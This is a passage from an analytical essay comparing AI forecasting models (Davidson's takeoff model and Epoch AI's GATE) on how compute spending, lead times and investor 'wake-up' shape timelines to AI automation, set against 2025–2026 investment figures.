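Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose growth falls to a third of its trend rate. A milestone that was due one year after the slowdown now takes three years, a two-year delay, and one that was due after three years takes nine, a six-year delay. The last row comes from a version of the model in which γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening in the test might suggest. If γ does fall, the main results understate the delay.

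The biggest reason to doubt the delays is that the theory rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. The AI Futures Model allows one, and software provides most of the progress in most of its simulations. In that model, slower growth in compute and staff delays the milestone by about one year. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they concern different milestones and different slowdowns, but much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how far AI researchers can substitute for compute. Kokotajlo also observed in December 2025 that METR's trend had become steeper since 2024, with a doubling time of about four months. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, the multiplier wasn't constant, and a multiplier fitted to the whole period would give dates that are too late.

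### Predetermined spending

Economists distinguish between exogenous variables and predetermined ones. A predetermined variable has its value for this year because of decisions people made earlier, and those decisions may have responded to everything else in the model. Spending on compute is a good candidate because the facilities take so long to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay at each scale:

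| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent AI chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A developer who decides today to spend $20 billion on a new site will get its compute in 2028 or 2029. Investors' current opinions therefore have little effect on global compute over the next two years, and a model that bases its compute figures for those years on construction plans loses very little accuracy. For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* follows the computing capacity of the largest data centres through 2028. The record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

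The same estimates imply that spending becomes endogenous over longer periods, because Epoch AI expects investors to build in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before paying for the next stage. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so the checks come further apart. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, while Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves that to about 2035.

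Lead times also limit growth in compute less than they seem to. They limit the total stock of chips, but the largest training run can take a bigger share of it. Epoch AI thought that this would let developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if investment slowed. A company can also rent chips that others have already installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, which leaves the top developers room to grow by taking a larger share. Once they have taken it, their growth will depend on total chip production, and AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Some companies also build much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

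### How quickly plans change

Copying company plans may be a poor way to forecast spending beyond the lead times, because companies can change their plans, as OpenAI has. The September 2025 article behind Whitfill and colleagues' projection had the headline "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem". Within about a year, reports had put the company's planned spending on compute through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion, then $856 billion, which is 43% more than the $600 billion figure. These figures may not all cover the same years or the same costs, so part of the increase could be a change in definition.

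A revision this large has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute spending at roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025. Suppose the plan covers 2026 to 2030 and spending grows steadily from that base. A total of $600 billion then requires growth of 86% a year, reaching about $290 billion in 2030, while a total of $856 billion requires 103% a year, reaching about $450 billion. If FLOP per dollar also rises 1.5-fold a year, compute grows about 2.8-fold a year under the smaller plan and 3.0-fold under the larger one. Under the proportional theory, a milestone five years away on the smaller plan would arrive about five months earlier on the larger one.

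The timing of the extra spending also matters. If OpenAI added most of it to 2029 and 2030, the revisions are consistent with predetermined spending, since the company could still change its budgets for those years. If it raised its budget for 2027, it must have found chips that other customers would have used, or suppliers who could deliver early. The totals alone don't show which of these happened.

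Revisions to the final years of a spending plan have the largest effect on a forecast like Whitfill and colleagues', because it extends the 2029–2030 growth rate indefinitely. If a company plans to increase spending by 20% in that last year, and FLOP per dollar rises 1.5-fold, compute grows 1.8-fold a year from then on. If the company revises the increase to 40%, compute grows 2.1-fold a year. Progress that takes five years at the faster rate takes 6.3 years at the slower one, so a company's guess about a single year can move a distant milestone by more than a year. Whitfill and colleagues describe their scenario as primarily illustrative, and their web app lets users enter any path for compute, including one that replaces OpenAI's old figures with newer ones. The model cannot predict revisions, so users have to enter them.

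## Spending that jumps at a threshold in Davidson's takeoff model

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), investment grows slowly until "wake-up", when investors and governments realise what AI could be worth. It then grows much faster.

The simulation runs up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a person can. He measures progress towards it by the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighted by what people earned from each in 2020. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 as the median date for AGI. The median time between AI that could automate 20% of the tasks and AI that could automate all of them is 3.6 years.

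### One time step of the model

Each time step begins with production. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) explains the idea with a simplified formula for gross world product:

$$Y = K^{0.5}\, L^{0.5(1-f)}\, C^{0.5f}$$

Here *K* is physical capital, *L* is human labour, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI systems, and *f* is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs. When *f* is 1, AI does all the cognitive work, and doubling compute raises output as much as doubling the workforce did when *f* was 0.

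Two similar formulas cover hardware research and software research. Physical equipment accounts for 30% of the work in hardware research and none in software research, so AI can take over more of software research. The model itself uses more complicated versions of all three formulas, in which the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from the tasks it can.

Research then improves hardware and software. Each time total research to date doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles 5.2 times for hardware research, and algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.25 times for software research. Both returns shrink as the technology approaches its physical limits.

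Output also pays for new chips:

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + Y_t \times s_t \times H_t$$

*F* is the computation that all the world's chips could do in a year, *s* is the share of gross world product (GWP) that is spent on compute, and *H* is FLOP per dollar. The largest training run uses a fraction φ of *F*.

The run's effective compute determines what AI can do in the next step. AI takes over a task once developers have completed a large enough training run and there is enough computing power left to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson's median guess is that AGI would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would take about 4 OOMs less. He calls this difference the effective FLOP gap and wouldn't be surprised if it were 1 OOM or 8. The new value of *f* goes into the three production formulas, and the cycle starts again.

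Because general productivity is exogenous, the model leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields, which Davidson thinks would make takeoff somewhat faster.

In the simplified formula, AI adds about 0.5 × *f* × *g<sub>E</sub>* to economic growth, where *f* is the share of cognitive tasks AI does and *g<sub>E</sub>* is the growth rate of effective compute. If AI does 20% of cognitive tasks and effective compute grows at 100% a year, output grows 10 percentage points faster. Davidson estimates that this feedback through output drives chip spending more than the growth he assumes after wake-up only when AI does about 45% of cognitive tasks. Bottlenecks would raise that figure. For a large part of the simulation, then, spending depends mainly on when wake-up happens and on the growth rates Davidson chose for the years after it.

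### What triggers wake-up and what it changes

Wake-up happens when AI could "readily" do 6% of cognitive tasks, meaning that organisations could profitably use AI for those tasks within a year if they made it a priority. About half of world output goes to wages, so 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year.

The threshold represents the point at which people who control large budgets, such as the leaders of powerful governments, technology companies and militaries, become convinced of AI's potential. Davidson expected this to happen at the latest when AI produced trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations. In 2022 the market for AI chips was only about $20 billion, while automating 20% of cognitive tasks would add $10 trillion to $20 trillion a year to the world economy, depending on which of his two calculations is used.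 He took the difference as a sign that investors and governments were greatly underestimating AI.

After wake-up, four growth rates change. All of them are continuous rates, and Davidson calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

| | Earlier growth rate | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 6% to 18% (semiconductor revenue) | 22% |
| Largest run's share of the world's compute | 150% from 2012 to 2018; zero in the model from 2030 until wake-up | 75%, until the room runs out |
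| Spending on hardware research | 4% to 5% | 17% |
| Spending on software research | 20% | 25% |

The budget for the largest run grows 97% a year at first and 22% a year once the run's share of the world's compute stops rising.

The research budgets matter less in the first years. Software research was already growing quickly, so algorithmic efficiency improves only slightly faster, at 31% a year instead of the 28% in Cotra's model. Faster hardware research would eventually raise the growth of FLOP per dollar from about 25% a year to 88%. But progress in the model depends on cumulative research, and a few years of larger budgets add little to it. Davidson puts the lag at more than ten years. He worries that this is too cautious, because research spending might jump at wake-up instead of just growing faster.

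The rates add up to growth in effective compute of about 153% a year, or 0.66 OOMs, just after wake-up. In Cotra's model, effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year before spending reaches its ceiling. Nearly all of the difference comes from the budget for the largest run.

### Where the growth rates come from

Davidson thinks money stops being the constraint after wake-up. In 2022, a buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips couldn't have found them, since Nvidia's data centre business had revenue of only about $10 billion. So he asked how quickly the world could make more chips if it tried as hard as it could, and looked for comparisons:

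| Comparison | Growth rate | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | TSMC can hire experts from its rivals, which a whole industry can't do |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20% to 45% | Chips have a much more complicated supply chain |
| Time to build a chip factory, 2 to 5 years | 14% to 35% | Assumes the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one |

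Davidson turned these into rough ranges of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%, and averaged their midpoints to get 22%. He would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

The comparisons are reasonable for a forecast of chip production, but they contain no information about investors. TSMC's workforce grew by only 8% a year, which makes 29% look hard to sustain. The munitions figure also depends on governments converting factories from other uses, and nobody can convert an ordinary factory to make advanced chips.

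Davidson also holds the price of a chip constant, so "spending" in his model means the number of chips and excludes price increases caused by a rush of buyers. This makes it hard to compare his 22% with companies' reported spending, which includes any price increases.

Davidson had less evidence for the largest run's share. From 2012 to 2018, the compute in the largest runs rose 300,000-fold, a rate of 210% a year. Subtracting 30% for cheaper compute and 30% for higher world spending leaves 150%. He expected engineering problems to slow this growth, since developers would have to spread training over many more chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the slower rate at 75% in its summary and at 110%, or one order of magnitude every two years, in the supporting discussion. His shorter summary has a similar inconsistency. The total of 97% uses the lower figure.

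To estimate how far the share could rise, Davidson assumed that one run could use at most about 10% of the world's compute in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 that was 3 to 4 OOMs more than the largest run had used. He expected spending on the largest run to grow about 400-fold by 2030 and the world's compute (excluding improvements in FLOP per dollar) about fivefold, which would leave 1 to 2 OOMs for the share to rise. For the start of takeoff he gives a range of 1 to 3 OOMs, though he also writes 1 to 4. At 75% a year, using up 3 OOMs would take nine years.

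The ceiling on compute spending is inconsistent too. Davidson writes that spending grows until it reaches 10% of GWP, then asks "Why 30%?" and explains how he reduced an initial 60%, roughly the share of output that goes to wages, to 10%. Elsewhere he refers to his "earlier assumption" of 30% and to semiconductor revenues of $30 trillion. The 30% seems to be left over from an earlier draft. If one run can use a tenth of the world's compute, spending on it is capped at 1% of GWP under the 10% ceiling and 3% under the 30% ceiling, compared with about 0.25% in Cotra's model.

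The choice of spending ceiling has little effect on the forecast. Davidson reports that simulations usually reach AGI before spending gets to 10% of GWP. Spending as a share of GWP grows at about 19% a year after wake-up, so it would reach a 30% ceiling about six years later than a 10% one.

### A change of belief rather than a flow of revenue

AI companies' revenue doesn't appear in the spending equations. Wake-up would happen as soon as AI could readily do 6% of tasks, even if regulation or slow adoption kept it out of most workplaces. If AI could do only 3%, investment would stay on its earlier trend, even if companies were earning large revenues from it. Unlike *GATE*, which has a planner, Davidson's model has no one who weighs the cost of compute against its return.

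Economic growth affects spending only because the model defines spending as a share of GWP. In Davidson's example, if AI raises GWP growth from 3% to 5%, world spending on compute grows at 24% instead of 22%. He calls this conservative, since a booming economy would probably put a rising share of its output into chip factories.

Comparing three worlds where AI passes the 6% threshold in the same year shows how much depends on the belief. In the first, wake-up is sudden and spending follows Davidson's rates, with room for the largest run's share to grow by 2 OOMs. In the second, opinion shifts gradually, so the growth rates rise linearly to Davidson's values over five years. In the third, wake-up never happens, so world spending on compute keeps growing at 12%, the middle of the range for semiconductor revenue, and the largest run's share stays the same. The table shows how many times larger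 the biggest training budget becomes, leaving out any boost from AI to economic growth.

| | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden wake-up | 18 | 130 | 900 |
| Gradual wake-up | 3 | 15 | 700 |
| No wake-up | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

A gradual wake-up makes a large difference after five years but very little after ten, because both scenarios eventually exhaust the same room for growth. Whether wake-up is sudden therefore matters most if AGI is only a few orders of magnitude away.

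Without a wake-up, AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and investors would still ignore it. AI would continue to raise spending by raising output, but the effect would be weak. If effective compute grew at 68% a year (12% from spending and 28% each from hardware and algorithms), AI would add about 7 percentage points to both economic growth and the growth of chip spending, far less than the 85 points that wake-up adds at first. Davidson would consider this scenario impossible in practice, since he expects a response by the time AI earns trillions. But the equations allow it because they contain no link from earnings to investment.

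Spending also affects belief, because a larger training run produces more capable AI, which brings wake-up closer. Davidson raises this as a possible reason not to scale up training quickly, since doing so could bring AGI forward by many years. He also argues, on the other side, that scaling up early uses some of the room for further scaling that could otherwise drive a very fast takeoff later.

### How the spread of tasks moves wake-up

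The date of wake-up also depends on how much additional compute AI needs at each stage between performing 1% and 100% of tasks. Davidson sets only the compute gap between 20% and 100%, and the model makes the gap between 1% and 20% half as wide, so an upper gap of 4 OOMs gives a lower gap of 2 OOMs. His best guess is that the lower gap is at least as wide as the upper one. He didn't use this guess because, if AGI needs relatively little compute, it would imply that the AI of 2022 could already do far more than 1% of tasks.

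Suppose AI needs 2 OOMs more compute to perform 20% of tasks than to perform 1%, and the percentage rises by a constant factor with each OOM. AI then reaches 6%, the threshold at which investors wake up, about 0.8 OOMs before it reaches 20%. If the gap is 4 OOMs, AI reaches 6% about 1.6 OOMs before 20%. With the compute needed for 20% unchanged, wake-up comes 0.8 OOMs earlier, or a little over two years at the pace of Cotra's model. One can object that investors wake up too late in Davidson's model if most tasks need compute near the top of the range and the easier ones are spread thinly below.

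The objection depends on which quantities stay fixed. If AGI still takes 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and the gap between 20% and 100% shrinks from 4 OOMs to 2, the tasks also bunch together near the top. But AI reaches 6% at about 10<sup>33.6</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>31.2</sup>, so wake-up comes much later and the takeoff after it is shorter.

### An update with newer data

A 2025 update with newer data moved the model's main forecast for full automation from 2040 to about 2030. It used Epoch AI's estimates to raise the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold. It also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Extrapolating from that starting point gives a requirement for full automation of about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, almost 4 orders of magnitude less than in the original.

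Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028. Three scenarios with different assumptions gave dates of 2026, 2027–2028 and 2035, and the update's overall mean was 2030.

The assumption about 2024 is the weakest part. The update gives a range of 1% to 10% and supports it with tests where AI matched skilled researchers on tasks of up to a few hours. Those tests show that AI can do some research work, but converting their results into a percentage of all research tasks takes a lot of guesswork.

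The update also leaves out most of the spending feedback. It uses spreadsheets for its scenarios because the online version of the model doesn't allow fine adjustments, and the spreadsheets omit the model's loops through the economy and research. A manual adjustment restores the effect of AI on algorithms late in the simulation. The main scenario also slows the growth of compute from 2025, on the grounds that a developer would otherwise have to spend close to $1 trillion soon after 2030, which is unlikely unless AI seems very close to AGI.

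That reasoning describes a feedback, because developers would spend the money if AI were good enough. But the spreadsheet applies the slowdown without checking how good AI is, so the spending path is exogenous again in both the main and slow scenarios. In the main scenario, AI is close to full automation by 2027, so developers might well be willing to pay. The slowdown probably does little harm there, since training in 2027 needs data centres costing only about $10 billion. It matters more in the slow scenario, where developers reach the financial limit before AI is good enough to justify going past it.

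### Has wake-up happened?

By the update's numbers, AI should have crossed the threshold already. If late-2024 systems could do 2.5% of tasks, they were about 0.6 OOMs short of 6%, and growth of 12-fold a year would close that gap in six or seven months. But this estimate is for AI research, and AI may be further behind in other work. AI products earn far less than the $3 trillion a year that 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth, though slow adoption could explain some of the difference.

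Spending gives clearer evidence. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If half of that pays for chips, spending on AI chips has grown about 25-fold from Davidson's estimate of $20 billion in 2022, or 80% a year. He expected 22% after wake-up and thought 40% would be surprising. Some of the excess comes from higher prices and from manufacturers switching from other chips to AI chips, which he wouldn't count as growth in the world's supply. Even so, investment on this scale looks like a wake-up among technology companies.

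The budget of the largest training run has grown about as fast as Davidson's model predicts, but mostly because the whole industry has grown. It rose from about $10 million for Google's PaLM in 2022 to roughly $400 million for the record run in mid-2026, or 92% a year, compared with Davidson's 97%. He expected most of the growth to come from a rising share of the world's compute, but the record run has gone only from about 0.05% of yearly spending on AI chips to about 0.08%. Measured from GPT-4, which cost $40 million, the share has fallen.

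Training budgets did not jump suddenly either. The cost of the largest runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 88% at a continuous rate, so it was already growing at nearly the wake-up rate years before most investors paid attention to AI. A gradual wake-up describes the past few years better than a threshold does.

The unused share leaves room for the largest run's budget to grow faster than total spending. Raising the largest run's share from 0.08% to Davidson's limit of 10% would add about 2 OOMs, within his range of 1 to 3. This would take about six years if developers began to raise the share at the 75% a year he assumed.

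## Spending chosen by an optimising planner in Epoch AI's GATE model

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a social planner decides how much the whole world invests in AI each year, based on the costs and benefits of automation. The modeller therefore doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess, as Davidson did, how quickly spending would grow after wake-up. But the planner invests many times more than anyone does in reality, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how to interpret this gap.

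### From investment to output and back

The AI development module turns money into effective compute. If *Q* is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can do in a year, then

$$\dot{Q} = I_q H - \delta_Q Q, \qquad C = Q \times S$$

The dot means the rate of change, *I<sub>q</sub>* is the value of new chips at ordinary prices, *H* is the computing capacity that a dollar buys, *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *C* is total effective compute. About 30% of the chips wear out each year (δ<sub>Q</sub>). Better algorithms improve every installed chip, while better chip designs only affect new purchases.

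Some of *C* trains AI and the rest runs it. GATE treats training as one continuous run, so the best AI's training compute is all the compute the planner has put into training so far. Using more compute to run an AI can make up for some missing training. By default, an AI can use up to 100,000 times more compute on a hard task, and each 100-fold increase is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, so the full increase is worth 2.5 orders of magnitude more training compute.

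The automation module converts that reach into a share of tasks. AI does 10% of tasks at the start, and this share doesn't rise until reach passes about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP. Each further OOM automates about another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP. The last figure comes from Cotra's 2020 report, which measured compute with 2020 algorithms, whereas *GATE* measures it with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, the requirement is about 2.4 OOMs too high.

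Even so, AI starts close to the threshold. The largest training run in early 2025 had used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so AI had a reach of about 10<sup>28.2</sup> and needed roughly 230 times more training compute to begin automating new tasks. By default, the world's AI chips can do 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year, 200 times the size of that run. Davidson limited a single run to about a tenth of the world's compute, but the planner has no such limit and could do almost all the training needed in a year by switching every chip to it.

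GATE uses non-training compute to run "digital workers". Matching one person takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10<sup>24</sup> on the hardest, enough to keep about 30 Nvidia H100 chips busy all year.

The macroeconomic module combines digital and human workers with ordinary capital, *K*, to give world output:

$$Y = A\,W^{0.65}K^{0.35}, \qquad W = \left(\int_0^1 W_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

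*W<sub>i</sub>* is the number of workers of both kinds on task *i*, *W* is the total effective labour, and *A* is general productivity, which stays constant. By default, ρ is −0.65. A negative value means that a shortage of work on one task holds back the rest. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks and people moved freely to the other half, effective labour would be only 5.8 times what it was without AI. This limit disappears once AI can do every task, which makes the last tasks very valuable to automate.

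The planner then divides output between consumption, capital and AI, and the cycle starts again.

### The planner's problem

The planner maximises the present value of an average household's satisfaction from consumption:

$$\max \int_0^{\infty} u(c_t)\,e^{-(\beta - g_L)t}\,dt, \qquad u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

Consumption per person is *c*, the satisfaction it brings is *u*, the discount rate β is 5% a year and population growth *g<sub>L</sub>* is 0.25%. The parameter η, set at 1.45, controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner makes eight kinds of choice at every point in time:

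| Symbol | Choice |
|---|---|
| *c* | Consumption per person |
| *I<sub>Q</sub>* | Investment in compute |
| *I<sub>H</sub>* | Spending on hardware research |
| *I<sub>S</sub>* | Spending on software research |
| *I<sub>K</sub>* | Investment in ordinary capital |
| *D* | Effective compute for training |
| *C<sub>i</sub>* | Effective compute for running AI on task *i* |
| *L<sub>i</sub>* | Human workers on task *i* |

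Two budgets limit these choices. One covers money and the other covers compute:

$$Lc + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K \le Y, \qquad D + \int_0^1 C_i\,di \le C$$

No formula gives the solution, so the software starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. The calculation covers 160 years in one-year steps. Each year's shares of output and compute determine the best division of workers and compute between tasks, which leaves five free decisions a year, or 800 in total. Epoch AI warns that the search can go wrong for some settings and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

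### Why the planner invests before AI earns anything

Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue in *AI and explosive growth redux* that full automation would capture much of this value. An investment that brings full automation forward by a year is therefore worth an enormous amount, even if it earns nothing before then.

As a rough illustration, suppose an extra year of full automation is worth $50 trillion and is ten years away. Discounting at 5% a year reduces this to about $30 trillion. If people are twice as rich by then, each extra dollar matters only 37% as much to them, so the planner would pay about $11 trillion today. The same reasoning makes the planner more reluctant to invest when growth is very fast, because the return it requires is β + η*g*, where *g* is the growth of consumption per person. This return is about 9% a year when *g* is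 3%, but 34% when *g* is 20%.

The planner also doesn't need revenue to buy compute, because it can take the money from consumption or ordinary investment. A company has to pay from sales, savings, loans or new shares, and its investors can refuse. In Davidson's terms, the planner's "wake-up" has already happened when the simulation begins.

Spending jumps in the first year because the simulation starts with the chips that real investors had bought by 2025, far fewer than the planner would have chosen. A planner in charge since 2015 would presumably have built up compute earlier and needed a smaller increase at the start.

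### What holds the planner back

Compute gets more expensive when the planner buys it quickly. This adjustment cost represents shortages of chip factories, specialised machines and materials. If *x* is the amount of new compute in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the planner pays this multiple of the ordinary price:

$$\frac{I_Q}{I_q} = \frac{(a_Q x + 1)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a_Q x}$$

χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4 by default. The timescale *a<sub>Q</sub>* is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory.

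| New compute in a year, as a share of the stock | Growth of the stock after wear | Cost compared with the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 70% | 10 times |
| 200% | 170% | 39 times |
| 300% | 270% | 100 times |

The planner also has reason to start early because faster expansion costs much more. Quadrupling the stock in one year costs 300 times the ordinary price of the original stock. Doubling it twice over two years costs 30 times that price, ignoring wear.

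Ordinary capital has a much milder penalty. Expanding it by 10% in a year costs 5% extra, and doubling it costs 50% extra. *GATE* appears to make a mistake in explaining the timescale. It states that investing an amount equal to the current stock in a year loses about 70% of the money when χ is 2 and the timescale is one year. By the model's formula, about 73% becomes capital and 27% is lost.

Research has diminishing returns too. For hardware, the growth rate of efficiency is

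$$g_H = \theta_H\, H^{-\phi_H}\, I_H^{\,\lambda_H}$$

and software has the same equation with its own parameters. The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget makes efficiency grow only 10% faster, and a hundredfold increase doesn't quite double the growth rate. The exponent φ makes improvements harder to find as efficiency rises. In the long run, each doubling of the budget brings about 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency and 0.4 of software efficiency, while Davidson has 5.2 and 1.25 for each doubling of total research to date. Progress also slows as technology approaches its limits, which are 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

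The last restraint is an optional "R&D wedge", which represents benefits of research that go to competitors and the public. The planner underestimates the effect of research by dividing the budget by a factor ξ, with a default of 8, and never learns from the mistake. This is weaker than it sounds. If the planner puts *I*/ξ into the equation above in place of *I*, the return on an extra dollar falls by a factor of ξ<sup>0.14</sup>, so a wedge of 10 cuts it by only 28%. A company that kept a tenth of the benefits of its research would see its return fall by 90%. (The formula that *GATE* prints for the marginal return seems to leave out a factor of 1/ξ, and taken literally it would make research look more attractive.)

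It is also unclear what the wedge does after the planner has planned. The paper describes a simulation in which research turns out to be as productive as it really is, but according to Epoch AI's documentation, the wedge also lowers the benefits to society, which makes it a pessimistic assumption. In both accounts, the wedge applies only to research and leaves the return on chips and data centres unchanged.

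### How much the planner spends

The main result is that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. With the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. According to *GATE*'s launch post, much of this money is diverted from ordinary capital, well before AI produces much value. Even with modest returns to research, the world in the model has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

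Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, later estimated the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion and gave the planner's starting share as 24% of world output. They don't explain why this is higher than the 20% from three months earlier. A wedge of 10 barely changes the figure. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks, reduces the share to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

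The planner's spending leads to equally extreme growth. World output grows by 23% in 2027 under the default settings, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely in reality. Growth can pass 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks. With the wedge, the doubt and a rule that workers can't change tasks, growth is still 12% when AI does 40% of tasks. According to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Ege Erdil, who started the project, doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

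Epoch AI calls these numbers conditional forecasts, which depend on the model's assumptions, and does not present them as its own forecast. It considers the qualitative patterns more reliable than the quantities.

Comparing budgets also makes the planner look much further ahead of the real world than comparing chips would, because most of the $20 trillion covers the extra cost of expanding quickly. If the stock starts at the default 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year and all the money goes into chips, $200 billion buys new compute equal to about 130% of the stock. Spending a hundred times as much, $20 trillion, buys about 510%, only four times the compute. If the starting stock is 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>, the highest estimate the paper mentions, $20 trillion buys six to seven times as much compute as $200 billion.

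### Does the world underinvest in AI?

The five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, spent about $380 billion on capex in 2025. Estimates in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* put the figure at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. These totals include some non-AI spending and leave out other investors, but this hardly matters because the planner's $25 trillion is about 66 times what the five companies spent in 2025. But by the model's own cost formula, it would have bought three to five times as much new compute as their 2025 spending.

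Potlogea and Ho suggest many possible reasons for the gap, including benefits that investors can't capture, uncertainty, future regulation or taxes, the cost of robots, people's tendency to assume things will stay normal, and mistakes in the model that investors can see. They say they can't identify the main one. They tentatively conclude that the results should move people somewhat towards thinking the world invests too little, and that this has to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

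Spending in 2026 is consistent with that conclusion. It has roughly doubled in a year, as one would expect if companies had been investing far too little and had begun to realise it, but it would also rise quickly in a bubble. The estimate for 2027 implies slower growth of 44%, and at that pace the five companies' spending wouldn't reach 20% of world output until about 2036. The model also can't show that faster spending would be good for the world, because it includes no harm from AI. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper, points out that companies ignore risks such as political instability and loss of control over weapons, so slowing AI development might benefit society.

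Another explanation is that investors don't believe the model's premises. Unlike real investors, the planner knows that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute this will take. Twelve of the thirteen other forecasts that Cunningham lists put AI's contribution to annual growth at 2.8 percentage points or less.

The adjustment cost formula gives a rough estimate of the doubt needed to explain the whole gap. Suppose the value of an extra chip is proportional to the probability that investors give to the planner's view of the future, and nothing else differs. Spending in 2025 then matches a probability of about 4%, and spending in 2026 about 7%. Those numbers seem plausible as averages across enthusiastic technology executives and sceptical shareholders. Doubt also explains the rise in spending, since each improvement in AI makes full automation easier to believe in. The calculation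 isn't strong evidence, though, because it attributes the whole gap to doubt. *Brief #13* discusses a paper that infers companies' beliefs from their spending, and Windfall Trust notes that any such inference needs assumptions about market power, adjustment costs and the probability of a boom.

Investors might also believe in full automation but hold back because most of the benefits would go to customers and competitors. Potlogea and Ho doubt that this is the whole explanation, since the wedge made so little difference. But that test is too weak to settle the question, because the wedge reduces the return on research only slightly and leaves the return on compute unchanged, whereas competition between AI companies would reduce the profits from both. Spending in 2026 gives the explanation some support, since most of the money goes into data centres, which the owner can rent to anyone, while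 the largest training run costs about 0.08% of yearly spending on AI chips. However, the planner also spends heavily on infrastructure, so this pattern doesn't clearly distinguish the planner from investors who expect others to get most of the benefits.

Competition can push spending in the other direction too. A planner leaves out market power and strategic behaviour, as *GATE* acknowledges, so the model can't show whether a dominant company would delay or hurry the release of its best AI. Golub notes that companies in a winner-take-all market may overinvest to secure future monopoly profits. He also explains that, apart from research benefits that spill over to others, the planner's solution would match the market's only with "sufficiently complete markets", meaning that people can trade and insure against nearly everything that matters. Companies deciding how much to spend on AI in 2026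 don't have such markets.

The frictions that *GATE* leaves out are the best explanation of why AI spending in 2025 came nowhere near the planner's $25 trillion. The world saves about 27% of its output, so the planner's 24% would leave little for factories, houses, roads and other investment. The planner can always get more chips by paying more, whereas a real buyer may find that none are for sale. By the figures that *GATE* cites, a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, so one begun in 2025 couldn't have supplied any chips that year. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace workers at every task, including physical ones, which overstates the gain from investing in AI. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles.

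These frictions don't explain why companies spent $380 billion rather than, say, $600 billion. Spending doubled the following year, so physical limits probably weren't the only constraint in 2025, and doubt about returns is a more likely reason for the rest of the shortfall. A planner model can't show how investors weigh revenue against expectations. Some omissions also make GATE too conservative. It leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields, which would speed up growth and could make investment even more attractive.

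Interest rates could help test whether investors share the planner's expectations, but the model has no prices, wages or interest rates. *GATE* suggests that a version with markets could be compared with reality earlier, because prices reflect what people expect. If households expected their consumption to grow by 20% a year, and valued it as the planner does, they would want a return of about 34% to save more. Government bonds pay far less, so most investors don't seem to expect such growth soon. They might still agree with the planner about what AI could do but expect the world to keep spending too little on it.

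## Expected returns and realised revenue as drivers of investment

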